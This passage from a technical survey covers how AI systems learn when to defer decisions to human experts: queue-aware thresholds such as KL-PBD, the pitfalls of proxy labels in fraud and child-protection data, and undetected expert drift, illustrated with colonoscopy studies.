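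threshold = 1 − full cost of deferral / error cost

The threshold is highest in the last round if nobody is waiting, because the new question then holds up no one else. If μ is the probability that the experts can finish at least one review in a round, this highest threshold is

1 − [review cost + (1 − μ) × holding cost / μ] / error cost

If every review is immediate, μ is 1 and the threshold is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the system defers whenever the model is less than 75% accurate. If μ is 0.35, there is a 0.65 probability that the question is not reviewed at the first chance. If so, it waits another 1/0.35, or about 2.9, rounds on average. The expected holding cost is 0.65 × 2.9 × 0.03, or about 0.056, which lowers the threshold to about 0.69.

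A longer queue lowers it much further. The following figures apply to the last round if the experts finish at most one review per round:

| Questions already waiting | Average wait in rounds | Full cost of deferral | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 5 | 16.1 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 9% |

The system sends an answer with a 50% chance of being right to the expert if one question is waiting, but accepts it if three are waiting. In the tests, the queue holds at most eight questions, and when it is full the system accepts every answer.

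A company with a strict limit on errors needs enough reviewers to meet it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which studies models whose reliability changes over time, identifies a limit beyond which no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely. If experts can review 35 of every 100 answers but the standard requires 40 reviews, any threshold that meets the standard adds at least 5 answers to the backlog for every 100 produced.

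### How KL-PBD learns the model's accuracy

The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, KL-PBD, uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy at each level. In every round, it does the following:

1. It adds the results of any reviews that the experts have just completed.
2. For each confidence level, it calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy.
3. It works out the best rule as if these lower bounds were the true accuracies, which gives a threshold for the current queue.
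4. It defers the new question if the lower bound for its level is below the threshold, and otherwise accepts the answer.

The lower bound depends on the number of completed reviews, N, at that level and on the share of them, a, in which the model was right. It is the smallest accuracy q, from 0 up to a, for which

N × [a log(a/q) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − q))] ≤ log T + log log T

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the KL in the name), which measures how poorly an accuracy of q fits an observed share of a. Deferred questions still in the queue don't count towards N.

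For 100,000 questions, the right-hand side is about 14. With no reviews, the bound is 0. If the model was right in all reviews so far, the bound is 0.25 after 10 reviews, 0.50 after 20 and 0.70 after 39. At 0.70 it exceeds the highest possible threshold, so the system accepts every answer at that level. If the model was right in only 80% of reviews, the bound takes about 490 reviews to pass 0.69. At 35 reviews per 100 rounds, this would take at least 1,400 rounds, even if the experts reviewed nothing else.

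A simpler, greedy method would use the observed accuracy itself, but it can stop getting the labels it needs to correct its estimate. Suppose reviews are immediate, so the threshold is 0.75, and the model's true accuracy at some level is 60%. The best rule defers all these questions. But there is a 60% chance that the first review finds the model right, which makes the observed accuracy 100%. The greedy method then accepts every later answer at that level and gets no more labels for it, so its estimate stays at 100%. The average loss from errors is then 0.40 per question for as long as the system runs, compared with 0.25 for a review.

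An estimate that is too low does less damage because it leads the system to defer, and each review helps to correct the estimate. KL-PBD therefore errs on the low side. The bonus that Montreuil and colleagues give to experts has a similar effect.

KL-PBD doesn't need a separate label-driven queue, because its model always gives the same answer. If a level isn't worth reviewing even on the most pessimistic estimate, more labels wouldn't change the decision to accept. On Lykouris and Weng's platform, more labels could still change the decision, because the system must choose whether to keep or remove a post even when it isn't worth reviewing. A moderation system that copied only KL-PBD's use of pessimistic estimates could therefore keep making the wrong choice.

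Pessimism can also lead KL-PBD to accept an answer that the best rule would defer. KL-PBD uses the lower bounds to calculate the threshold too, so if many levels look unreliable, it overestimates the value of a place in the queue.

### Guarantees for KL-PBD

Saketos and colleagues measure regret against a benchmark that is given the model's true accuracies but is subject to the same queue. With K confidence levels and T rounds, they prove that regret is at most of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The regret is of order K log T / γ if the model's accuracy at every confidence level is at least γ away from any threshold where the best rule's decision changes.

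Regret per question therefore tends to zero, unlike in the bounds of Lykouris and Weng, mostly because the benchmarks differ. According to Saketos and colleagues, Lykouris and Weng compare their algorithms with a system that reviews admitted posts immediately, so some of the measured regret comes from unavoidable waiting. The benchmark for KL-PBD is a rule that also has to wait.

The queue limit also keeps the delay from harming the learning much. At most eight labels can be outstanding at the start of a round, whereas the payments company has 1,300 outcomes pending.

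However, the guarantee is loose at the scale of the tests. For 100,000 questions spread evenly over 21 levels, the full worst-case bound is about 23,000, or 0.23 per question, which is nearly as large as the penalty for a review.

### Tests on three question sets

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and NuminaMath-TIR, and on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Two small Qwen language models supplied the answers. Each run drew 100,000 questions at random from one set and used a service probability of 0.35. The results are averages over 100 runs.

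The confidence scores were informative on the mathematics problems. A rule that treated each score as the probability of being right was competitive with KL-PBD, so learning the accuracies from scratch brought little benefit, at least over 100,000 questions.

On the medical questions, by contrast, the models' accuracy hardly varied with the score below 100%. Even at 100%, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that relies on the scores accepts an answer with a score of 90% and usually defers one with a score of 10%, although the model is about equally likely to be right on both. The rule's regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a version of the algorithm that needs fewer reviews before it accepts a level.

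KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret for all six combinations of model and question set, and the standard version had up to four times as much. Trusting the scores on medical questions therefore still led to at least five times as much regret as using the standard version. The greedy variant, which uses observed accuracy instead of the lower bound, had the loss-of-feedback problem described above.

In a separate test on the medical questions, Saketos and colleagues varied the experts' speed. When every review was immediate, an algorithm that ignored the queue did as well as KL-PBD. With slower experts, questions piled up, and an algorithm had to account for the queue to keep regret low.

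### When the reviewer is wrong

In both models, a completed review reveals the truth. Lykouris and Weng let reviewers observe the true cost of a post, and Saketos and colleagues assume that experts "always provide the correct answer". This assumption is reasonable for a mathematics problem that a competent reviewer can solve. In the tests, the correct answers in the datasets replaced expert reviews, so no review could be wrong.

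An analyst's verdict on a contested payment can be wrong, and the outcome may show this 13 weeks later. Neither model uses that outcome. Both count every disagreement between the model and the expert as the model's error, so the system can learn how accurate the model is but not how accurate the expert is.

The resulting error can be large. At the payments company, the model is right on 88% of payments and the analyst on 92%. If their mistakes are independent, then in 100 payments she corrects the model about 11 times and wrongly overrules it about 7 times, for a net gain of about 4 correct decisions. A system that treats every verdict as correct would count all 18 as corrections and estimate the model's accuracy at 82%. At $100 per mistake, it would value each review at $18 instead of $4.

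A less accurate analyst would look even more useful to the system. If she were right only 80% of the time, she would correct the model about 10 times in 100 payments and wrongly overrule it about 18 times. The system would count about 27 corrections and estimate the model's accuracy at 73%. It would then defer more payments and lengthen the queue, although the company would make fewer mistakes if it never deferred to her.

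## Proxy labels used in place of the outcome

The two queue models treat an expert's verdict as the truth about a case. A verdict used this way is a proxy label, a quickly available substitute for the outcome. According to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), a manual review usually produces a decision within minutes or hours, while a chargeback, the reversal of a payment the cardholder disputes, often comes late. A payments company that accepts its analysts' verdicts as labels can therefore update its deferral rule the same day instead of 13 weeks later. An early signal, by contrast, only helps predict an outcome that the system still waits for.

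### What each kind of proxy measures

An expert's verdict records her conclusion, and its accuracy as a label depends on how she reached it. In a card fraud case, if she phones the cardholder, she asks the same person whose complaint would later settle the case, so the verdict and the outcome will rarely differ. If she decides from the details on her screen alone, the label contains all her errors of judgement.

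A label from a second expert or a panel measures agreement between experts. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) write in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that when nobody can observe the outcome directly, labels usually come from a consensus or majority vote of experts. Such a label is wrong whenever most of the experts make the same mistake.

A company could also count an expert's answer as right when it matches the model's. This measures how often she agrees with the model, and it lowers her score when she corrects the model's mistakes, which is the reason for deferring to her.

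A recorded event, such as an arrest, reflects both whether something happened and whether anyone noticed and recorded it. Arrest records miss offences that the police never discover and include arrests of innocent people.

The table compares the first three for contested payments. It assumes that every answer is either "fraud" or "honest", that the model is right on 88% of payments and that the colleague who gives the second verdict is right on 92%. All errors are independent, except those of the analyst who copies the model.

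| Share of answers counted as right | Perfect analyst | Typical analyst | Analyst who copies the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the true outcome | 100% | 92% | 88% |
| Judged by her own verdict | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judged by a colleague's verdict | 92% | 85% | 82% |
| Judged by the model's answer | 88% | 82% | 100% |

Scoring by the colleague's verdict underrates all three analysts but ranks them correctly. Scoring by agreement with the model ranks the analyst who adds nothing first.

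### Separating the proxy from its target

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) develops a causal framework that distinguishes the ways a proxy can mislead. Y\* is the outcome the decision-maker cares about, which nobody observes directly, and Y is the proxy recorded in the database. The recorded details of a case, X, influence both the human's decision, D, and the model's prediction, while unrecorded information, Z, influences only the human's decision. In many tasks, D affects both Y\* and Y.

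Measurement error is a systematic difference between Y\* and Y. It can occur in any task, even one where the decision doesn't affect the outcome, such as estimating the nutritional content of a meal. The framework's other four biases arise only when the decision does affect the outcome.

An intervention effect occurs when a decision changes what happens next. For example, if a social worker visits a family, the visit may make the child safer. A model trained on what happened after such visits will then underestimate the risk to similar children who receive no visit.

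The remaining three biases concern selection. With selective labels, the outcome is not recorded for some cases. Selection bias arises when the information used to make past decisions also determines which groups are well represented in the data. Confounding occurs when a factor missing from the data influences both the decision and the outcome, such as a suspicious phone call that leads an analyst to decline a payment.

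Each problem needs its own remedy. Giving more weight to rarely approved kinds of payment can correct some selection bias, but if cardholders overlook half of all frauds, those frauds will still go unrecorded in the reweighted data. Guerdan and colleagues therefore divide the work into two steps. The first is to build a measurement model of how the available data relate to Y\*, and the second is to build a prediction model of the result. Testing on held-out data checks only the second step. They also classified earlier methods and found that several, including well-known deferral methods, rely on the assumption that Y equals Y\* and so correct none of the five biases.

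They also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what would still be wrong. If the proxy is an analyst's verdict, the perfect model would repeat all her mistakes.

### Arrest as a substitute for offending

Guerdan and colleagues give re-arrest as an example of measurement error. A court wants to know whether a defendant will offend again, but its data record only whether police arrested him again, which also depends on how the police work.

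Proxy labels can distort a comparison between a judge and a model. Suppose a court releases 100 defendants from each of two districts, and 30 from each district commit an offence before trial. The police arrest 18 of the 30 in the first district, which they patrol heavily, and 9 in the second. A model trained on arrests estimates the risk at 18% in the first district and 9% in the second. A judge who estimates 30% in both is right about offending, but the arrest records make her look too pessimistic and the model perfectly calibrated. Nothing in those records would train a deferral rule to send her these cases.

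The correction for late fraud reports, which divides by the share of events on record, doesn't work here. The police arrested 27 of the 60 offenders, or 45%. Dividing both districts' arrest rates by 0.45 gives 40% and 20%, so the first district still looks twice as risky as the second. The court would need to know the share of offenders arrested in each district separately, which arrest records can't provide. Waiting longer wouldn't reveal offences that the police never detect.

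The court can still calculate how large the measurement error would have to be to change its conclusion. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis and cite Fogliato and colleagues, who apply it to claims about fairness. In the example, recorded arrests are twice as common in the first district. If all arrests are of actual offenders, defendants there offend more often only if the police catch less than twice the share of offenders that they catch in the second district. To judge whether that is plausible, the court needs evidence from outside the arrest records, such as surveys of crime victims.

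A court that uses arrests as a proxy for offending can also misjudge the effect of an intervention. Suppose 30 out of 100 defendants would offend without supervision and the police would catch 45% of them, which makes 13.5 arrests on average. Supervision reduces the number of offenders to 20, but closer monitoring means that 75% of them are caught, which makes 15 arrests. Supervision has prevented 10 people from offending but increased arrests, so a judge who orders it would look worse than one who doesn't.

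Selection also distorts arrest as a label, because only released defendants can be arrested for a new offence before trial. Missed court dates avoid most of the measurement error, because the court sees who fails to appear, but they measure something other than offending.

### How an expert can appear never to be wrong

When the proxy is the expert's own verdict, the measurement error always favours her. The argument has five steps:

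1. The company records the analyst's verdict on a deferred payment as the label of that payment.
2. It measures accuracy as the share of answers that match the label.
3. The analyst's measured accuracy is therefore 100%, however often she is wrong.
4. The company judges the model by the same labels, so every disagreement counts as the model's mistake.
5. The rule therefore defers whenever the expected loss from disagreements exceeds the fee for a review, and deferral looks free of error.

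Step 3 follows from the first two by definition, so more verdicts from her cannot reveal the problem. In the training method of Mozannar and Sontag, if the expert always appears to be right, e(x) is 1 and the share for deferral, e(x) / (1 + e(x)), is 50%. The model's best answer gets half its own probability, or 49.5% if the model is 99% sure. If reviews are free, the system therefore defers every payment about which the model has any doubt.

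The argument is weak if the first premise does no harm, and it does almost none when the analyst has confirmed her verdict with the cardholder. The company can also train the model on her verdicts but wait for real outcomes before measuring her accuracy. That measurement is sound, but at least 13 weeks old.

### What a second reading adds

A common reply is that a second expert can supply the label. This removes the circularity as long as she works independently, without seeing the first verdict. If the company also knows how accurate she is, it can infer the first expert's accuracy from how often the two agree.

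With three analysts, it can even do this without knowing anyone's accuracy. Suppose two analysts have accuracies a and b, make errors independently, and are equally accurate on frauds and on honest payments. Then

2 × rate of agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three analysts form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If each pair agrees on 85.3% of payments, the left side of each equation is 0.706, and its square root is 0.84. If the analysts are better than chance, the company can then work out, without observing any outcomes, that each of them is right 92% of the time.

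Statisticians use a general version of this idea, called latent class analysis. Guerdan and colleagues note that it assumes different readings of a case are independent of one another, given the truth about that case. Experts who trained together, follow the same guidelines or see the same screen can easily violate this assumption.

To see what a shared error does, suppose two analysts review the same 100 payments and each gets 8 wrong. They make the same mistake on 6 payments, and each gets 2 more wrong that the other gets right. A third reviewer sees only the 4 payments on which they disagree and settles them correctly. The model gets 94 payments right, including the 6 that both analysts got wrong, and its 6 mistakes are on payments that both analysts got right.

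The panel's labels are wrong on the 6 shared mistakes, so the analysts are scored as right on all 6 and the model, which was right, is scored as wrong. The middle column of the table shows the results if the analysts and the model had the same accuracies but made independent errors.

| Share of answers counted as right | True outcome | Panel labels, independent errors | Panel labels, six shared errors |
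|---|---|---|---|
| Either analyst | 92% | 92.6% | 98% |
| Model | 94% | 93.4% | 88% |

If the errors are independent, the panel reduces the model's apparent lead from 2 points to about 1 but still ranks the model ahead of the analyst. If the errors are shared, the panel puts the analyst 10 points ahead. In that case, if a mistake costs $100, the company would believe that a review saves $10 per payment, when it actually loses $2 before the fee.

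The rate of agreement doesn't reveal whether analysts make the same mistakes. The analysts agree on about 85% of payments when their errors are independent and on 96% when they share six errors. A manager who takes agreement as a sign of quality would therefore trust the worse panel more. Adding more analysts who are fooled by the same payments doesn't help. With three such analysts, the formula above would put their accuracy at 98%. The company needs a second reader who works from different evidence, such as someone who phones the cardholder.

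### Learning from cases on which experts agree

Most organisations can't afford second readings for every case. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a way to estimate agreement when only one expert has assessed each case. They were concerned about measurement error in recorded outcomes and wanted to use experts' judgement to correct it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the expert's decision from the recorded details of the case.
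2. Select the cases for which it predicts one decision with a probability above 95%, and keep those in which the expert did make that decision.
3. Check that the prediction reflects the decisions of many experts and not just one or a few.
4. Use the expert's decision as the label for the remaining cases in this group and the recorded outcome as the label for all other cases, then train the final model on the combined labels.

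The third step is necessary because experts don't always receive a random mix of cases. If one call worker handles every night call, the model may predict night-time decisions very accurately just because her own decisions are consistent. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore calculate each expert's influence, which is how much a prediction would change if that expert's past cases counted slightly more in training.

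They rank the experts by the size of their influence s, with the largest first, and calculate the centre of mass

(1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + k × s_k) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k)

If four experts have influences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the centre of mass is 2.0. If one expert has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the centre of mass is 1.06, a sign that the prediction depends on one person. A case passes if its centre of mass is high enough and most of the influence supports the predicted decision. It also passes if no expert has appreciable influence on the prediction.

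The method can't learn from information that experts gather outside the record. If a decision depends on what a caller said, the model can't predict it with 95% confidence, so the case stays out of the group. This keeps the model from learning some false lessons, but the method also captures none of the skill a fraud analyst shows on the phone.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also propose a deferral rule that sends the consistent cases to a human and trains the model only on the rest. This is a strange way to use scarce experts, because a model that imitates them would give the same answer on about 95% of those cases. They acknowledge that deferring and imitating should perform almost identically if the experts are the same people. They see one advantage of deferring as preventing experts from mistaking a copy of their own opinion for independent confirmation.

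### Results from child protection

They returned to the Allegheny County hotline data and tested the method on 46,544 calls, using only the first call about each child. No risk model was in use when the calls came in. The recorded outcome was again placement outside the home, but call workers look for any child at risk, and many of these children can stay at home with support.

The researchers withheld two other records from the models during training. One showed whether the social worker who visited found the allegations substantiated, and the other whether the family was offered services. They then counted how many of the quarter of investigated calls that each model scored highest had led to placement, a substantiated allegation or services.

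A model trained only on placements failed to prioritise cases with substantiated allegations or services. A model trained only on call workers' decisions did much better on those cases but much worse on placements. The model trained on combined labels improved considerably on both hidden records (substantiated allegations and services) and still predicted placements well. An existing deferral method by Madras and colleagues matched it on placements but did significantly worse on the hidden records, as expected, because that method optimises only for the recorded outcome.

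This is good evidence that placement alone misses something call workers notice. It is weaker evidence that the call workers are right, because the hidden records are also proxies. A social worker decides whether an allegation is substantiated, and an agency decides whether to offer services. If these people share the call workers' beliefs, their records will match the call workers' decisions even where both are wrong. The evaluation also covers only calls that someone chose to investigate.

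The combined labels had little effect on the racial make-up of the highest-scoring quarter of calls. About 50% of these calls involved at least one Black child, compared with 49% for the model trained on placements. Among all calls, the share was 40%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2018 version used experts' verdicts only for missing outcomes. In their tests, it had little effect on the real data because few rejections were predictable enough to qualify. It had a large effect on partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed that data so that the confident rejections were correct.

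### When every expert has the same bias

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, records of decisions can't confirm that consistent experts are right, so they used simulations to test what happens when the experts are wrong. They took vital signs from real emergency patients and simulated 20 triage experts who decided which patients should have priority. Patients needed priority if they were later admitted to hospital, reported severe pain or were over 65, but the only recorded outcome was admission.

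The simulations measured how well a model ranks patients. A score of 1 means the model ranks everyone who needs priority above everyone who doesn't, and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the experts were reliable about pain and age but poor at judging the other patients, combined labels raised the score from 0.80 to 0.86. The researchers then gave the experts various biases against women.

| Bias of the simulated experts | Recorded outcomes only | Combined labels | Change in women's selection rate relative to men's, in percentage points |
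|---|---|---|---|
| Half of them reject every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 | −10 |
| All of them reject 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 | −19 |
| One expert sees 95% of women and rejects all of those she sees | 0.795 | 0.801 | −21 |
| All of them reject every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 | −59 |

The method copes with the first three biases because few of the biased decisions pass its checks. If only half of the experts are biased, or if the rejection rate is only 80%, rejection is less than 95% predictable. In the third case, the influence check can detect that the prediction depends on one person. But when every expert rejects every woman, the decisions pass all the checks because the method can't distinguish unanimous bias from expertise, and the final model learns the bias.

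The last column shows a warning sign that a company could calculate without knowing the true outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after the experts' labels are added. A shift of 59 points should cause alarm. But the 21-point shift in the third case came with slightly better ranking, so a moderate shift could mean that the labels either introduced a bias or corrected one.

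A fraud team could have the same problem. If all its analysts decline every payment from a certain country, those payments never have an outcome, and the method labels them "fraud" because the analysts agreed. The argument is then circular for exactly the cases that the method treats as most reliable.

### Training separately on quick and late fraud labels

Card-fraud systems often have both a proxy and the outcome, but for different payments and at different times. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) studied such a system in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. A model ranks the day's payments by risk, and investigators check the riskiest ones by calling the cardholders. These quick verdicts cover a tiny fraction of all payments. The rest get their labels days later, once the waiting period for complaints has ended.

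Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that the two kinds of label pose different learning problems. The quick verdicts are recent, while the late labels may describe fraud schemes that criminals have already abandoned. Frauds usually make up less than 1% of all payments but can be half or more of those that investigators check. The model also selects the payments to be checked, so a classifier trained only on them may perform poorly on ordinary purchases.

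If all the labels go into one training set, the quick ones have almost no influence. If investigators check 100 of 200,000 payments a day, a week of verdicts adds 700 labels, while a single older day adds 200,000 late ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead train one classifier on the verdicts and another on the late labels, then average the two fraud probabilities. If a new scheme has appeared only in recent verdicts, the first classifier might give a payment that fits the scheme an 80% probability of fraud and the second 10%. The average of 45% could still place it among the day's riskiest payments.

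On two sets of real transactions, this made a substantially larger share of the payments sent to investigators frauds than pooling the labels did. The advantage also appeared when the researchers altered the data so that fraud patterns changed on particular days, which supports their explanation that separate training reacts faster to change. A longer version, *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), tested the approach on more than 75 million online payments from three years. It describes how investigators also check the other recent payments on a card, so one call can provide several labels. It gives one month as an example of the waiting period for payments that nobody disputes.

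In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues studied which cases investigators should check and whether unchecked payments could be useful before their outcomes arrive. For their tests on fraudulent cards, they kept the two classifiers and combined them with a weighted average. They used data on 12 million payments over 60 days, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and allowed 100 checks a day.

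The most successful strategy was to check the riskiest payments and, each day, label 1,000 others chosen at random as genuine, without checking them or waiting for their outcomes. In a test with a single classifier, this increased the precision of the 100 riskiest alerts by 5.84%. In the test on cards, which used the two classifiers, the best version gained 3.21%. These gains came from the extra labels, not from training the classifiers separately. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, only about 2 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong, and the random sample represented ordinary payments better than the investigators' alerts could.

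The same assumption would be useless for judging an analyst, because it would count every fraud she approved as a correct decision.

These results also provide little evidence about how reliable investigators are. The researchers replayed old transactions and used each strategy to select payments to check, including some that investigators may never have examined. They therefore had to use the final label in the records as the investigator's verdict. Carcillo and colleagues note that the records don't show whether the company's system discovered a fraud or the cardholder reported it. The tests measure the benefit of getting accurate labels early, but in practice an investigator's verdict can be wrong.

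When Carcillo and colleagues used 5 of the 100 daily checks on random payments, the precision of fraud detection fell significantly compared with always checking the riskiest payments. So few random checks would also reveal little about missed frauds. Over 60 days they would cover 300 payments, which would include less than one fraud on average at a fraud rate of 0.2%. Random checks work better on contested payments, where fraud is more common.

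## Expert drift that goes unnoticed until outcomes arrive

Expert drift is a change over time in how accurate an expert is on a given kind of case. The payments company can miss drift in its analyst because outcomes take 13 weeks to settle, so it decides whether to send her a payment today based on how good her decisions were 13 weeks ago. Drift does the most damage when her accuracy falls below the model's, because deferring to her then makes the company's results worse, and no settled outcome shows it yet.

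### Drift, case mix and thresholds

Expert drift means that e(x), the deferral rule's term for the probability that the expert is right about case x, changes while x stays the same. Accuracy may fall because the expert is tired, rushed or out of practice. An analyst who works exactly as before also becomes less accurate if criminals learn to imitate honest customers.

An expert's average accuracy can fall without any drift. Suppose the analyst is right on 97% of simple payments and 72% of difficult ones, and 20% of her payments are difficult, so her average is 92%. If the share of difficult payments rises to 52%, her average falls to 84%, although she decides each kind as well as before. An easier mix can also hide drift. If she becomes 5 points worse on both kinds but difficult payments stop arriving, her average stays at 92%. A deferral rule can itself change the mix, because it sends her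 different payments as it learns.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) draws the same distinction for models. Real drift is a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, and virtual drift is a change in the inputs alone. In Oda's tests, standard detectors that monitor only a model's errors also raised alarms for virtual drift. Similarly, a company that monitors only an analyst's overall error rate would wrongly blame her when her cases get harder.

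A changed approval threshold is harder to tell apart from drift, because it does alter accuracy. If the strict analyst in the earlier example adopts the lenient one's threshold, her recorded errors rise from 5 to 9 per 100 doubtful payments, which looks like lost skill, but her total errors fall from 28 to 16. Her approval rate also rises from 70% to 90%, which is a clue that her threshold has changed. The deferral rule has to allow for both lost skill and a new threshold, but a manager can reverse only the new threshold with an instruction.

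### Detection rates after doctors worked with AI

Expert drift has been measured in colonoscopy because one indicator of a doctor's performance, the adenoma detection rate, is available quickly. It is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. A hospital can calculate this rate as soon as the laboratory has examined the tissue, whereas a missed adenoma may be discovered only years later.

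*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues that used this rate at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that helps doctors detect such growths during the examination. From then on, they randomly assigned examinations, by date, to be done with or without it. The study compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

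According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the introduction (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

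A detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas and on how often the doctor finds one in those patients. If 40% of patients had adenomas in both periods, doctors went from finding them in 71% of those patients to finding them in 56%. If doctors kept finding them in 71%, the share of patients with adenomas must have fallen from 40% to about 32%. Both explanations fit the same detection rates, so the case for lost skill depends on how similar the two groups of patients were.

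Zhou reports that 62% of the patients were women before the software was introduced and 55% afterwards. Men in the study were more likely to have an adenoma detected, so this difference should have raised the detection rate and can't explain its fall. More seriously, the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later examinations without the software were randomly assigned. If doctors preferred to use the software on patients they thought likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer. Zhou also notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds general trends and the season as possible explanations.

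Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. In Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, he also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months. These are good objections to blaming the software, but they matter less for a deferral rule, because a hurried expert who misses more adenomas is still less accurate. Only a change in the patients would mean that no expert drift had occurred.

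A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline in how often doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 mm. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| | Before | With software | After removal | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% interval) |
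|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The less experienced doctors seem to have ended 4 points higher, but the odds ratio, which accounts for who did the examinations, is close to 1. Two doctors with low rates did only 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the group average rose even though individual doctors improved little. For the experienced doctors, the interval is still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

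Individual results varied much more than the averages. Six doctors found polyps less often in the last phase than in the first, five more often, and two about equally often. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% of 216 examinations to 28.5% of 260. That is 1.8 standard errors, which isn't unusual for the largest fall in a small group. A deferral rule needs information about each doctor, but even a few hundred examinations per doctor aren't enough to tell whether one of them has changed. The measure also depends on a size threshold, and doctors estimate polyp size themselves, so one who starts to judge sizes more generously will appear to find more.

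Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it, so any effect may have worn off. A deferral system resembles the Polish setting in that the model stays in use, but its expert decides the deferred cases alone instead of watching for prompts on a screen. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites as reassuring a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without the software did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve or decline for other reasons over such a long period.

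The evidence that working with AI makes experts less accurate is therefore weak. But if outcomes take three months to arrive, the possibility that accuracy falls by several points in that time is enough to cause trouble.

### Why no rule can react to an invisible fall

In colonoscopy, a quick count moved long before anyone could know about missed cancers. If nothing moves, no deferral rule can respond in time. Suppose the analyst's accuracy falls from 92% to 84% on 1 March. The argument has three premises:

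1. On any day, the deferral rule can use only what the company has observed by then.
2. The company learns no outcome of a decision made after the fall until 13 weeks later.
3. The fall doesn't affect anything else the company observes in those 13 weeks, including the payments, the model's answers, the analyst's verdicts and review times, and the outcomes of older payments.

Every possible record of those 13 weeks is therefore exactly as likely with the fall as without it. The rule bases its choices on that record, so it makes each choice with the same probability either way. If it stops deferring in 30% of cases where she has become worse, it also stops in 30% of cases where she hasn't. Better statistics can't improve on this, because the record contains no information about the fall.

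*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) makes the argument about monitors that use only a model's inputs. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any figure calculated from them, even if the outcomes change. For a human expert, the third premise is a stronger assumption because it must also cover her behaviour.

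An expert's judgment can get worse without anyone noticing until outcomes arrive. Suppose an analyst who reviews payments for fraud relies partly on phone calls that leave no record, and she becomes worse at judging what customers tell her. She may decline as many payments of every kind as before but pick the wrong ones. If criminals start to imitate honest customers closely, her accuracy may fall even though she works exactly as she did before.

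The model is 4 percentage points less accurate than the analyst if she is still at 92%, and 4 points more accurate if she has fallen to 84%. If the company doesn't know which is true, its best guarantee comes from splitting the 1,300 payments evenly, as when it knew nothing about either option. This leads to 26 more errors than sending every payment to the more accurate of the two.

### The cost of each change

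A company that still relies on her old accuracy of 92% sends her every payment and makes 0.04 × 1,300 = 52 extra errors before it receives the first outcome from after her accuracy fell.

Once those outcomes start to arrive, the company needs only about 90 of them to detect a fall in accuracy from 92% to 84% with a probability of 80%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. It expects about 7 errors in 90 payments at the old accuracy and 14 at the new one. An alarm at 12 errors would catch the fall about 80% of the time, and would go off about 5.5% of the time if accuracy had not fallen. At 100 payments a week, collecting 90 outcomes takes less than a week and results in about 4 extra errors. The company spends 13 of the roughly 14 weeks waiting for the first outcomes, so a better test can save only a few days.

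A company that repeated this test on every new batch would have about three false alarms a year. Oda points out that repeating an ordinary test is not valid for continuous monitoring and uses a method that remains valid however often someone checks the results. This method took about 20% longer to detect changes. In the example, that would mean about 18 more outcomes, which is few compared with the 1,300 payments decided during the wait.

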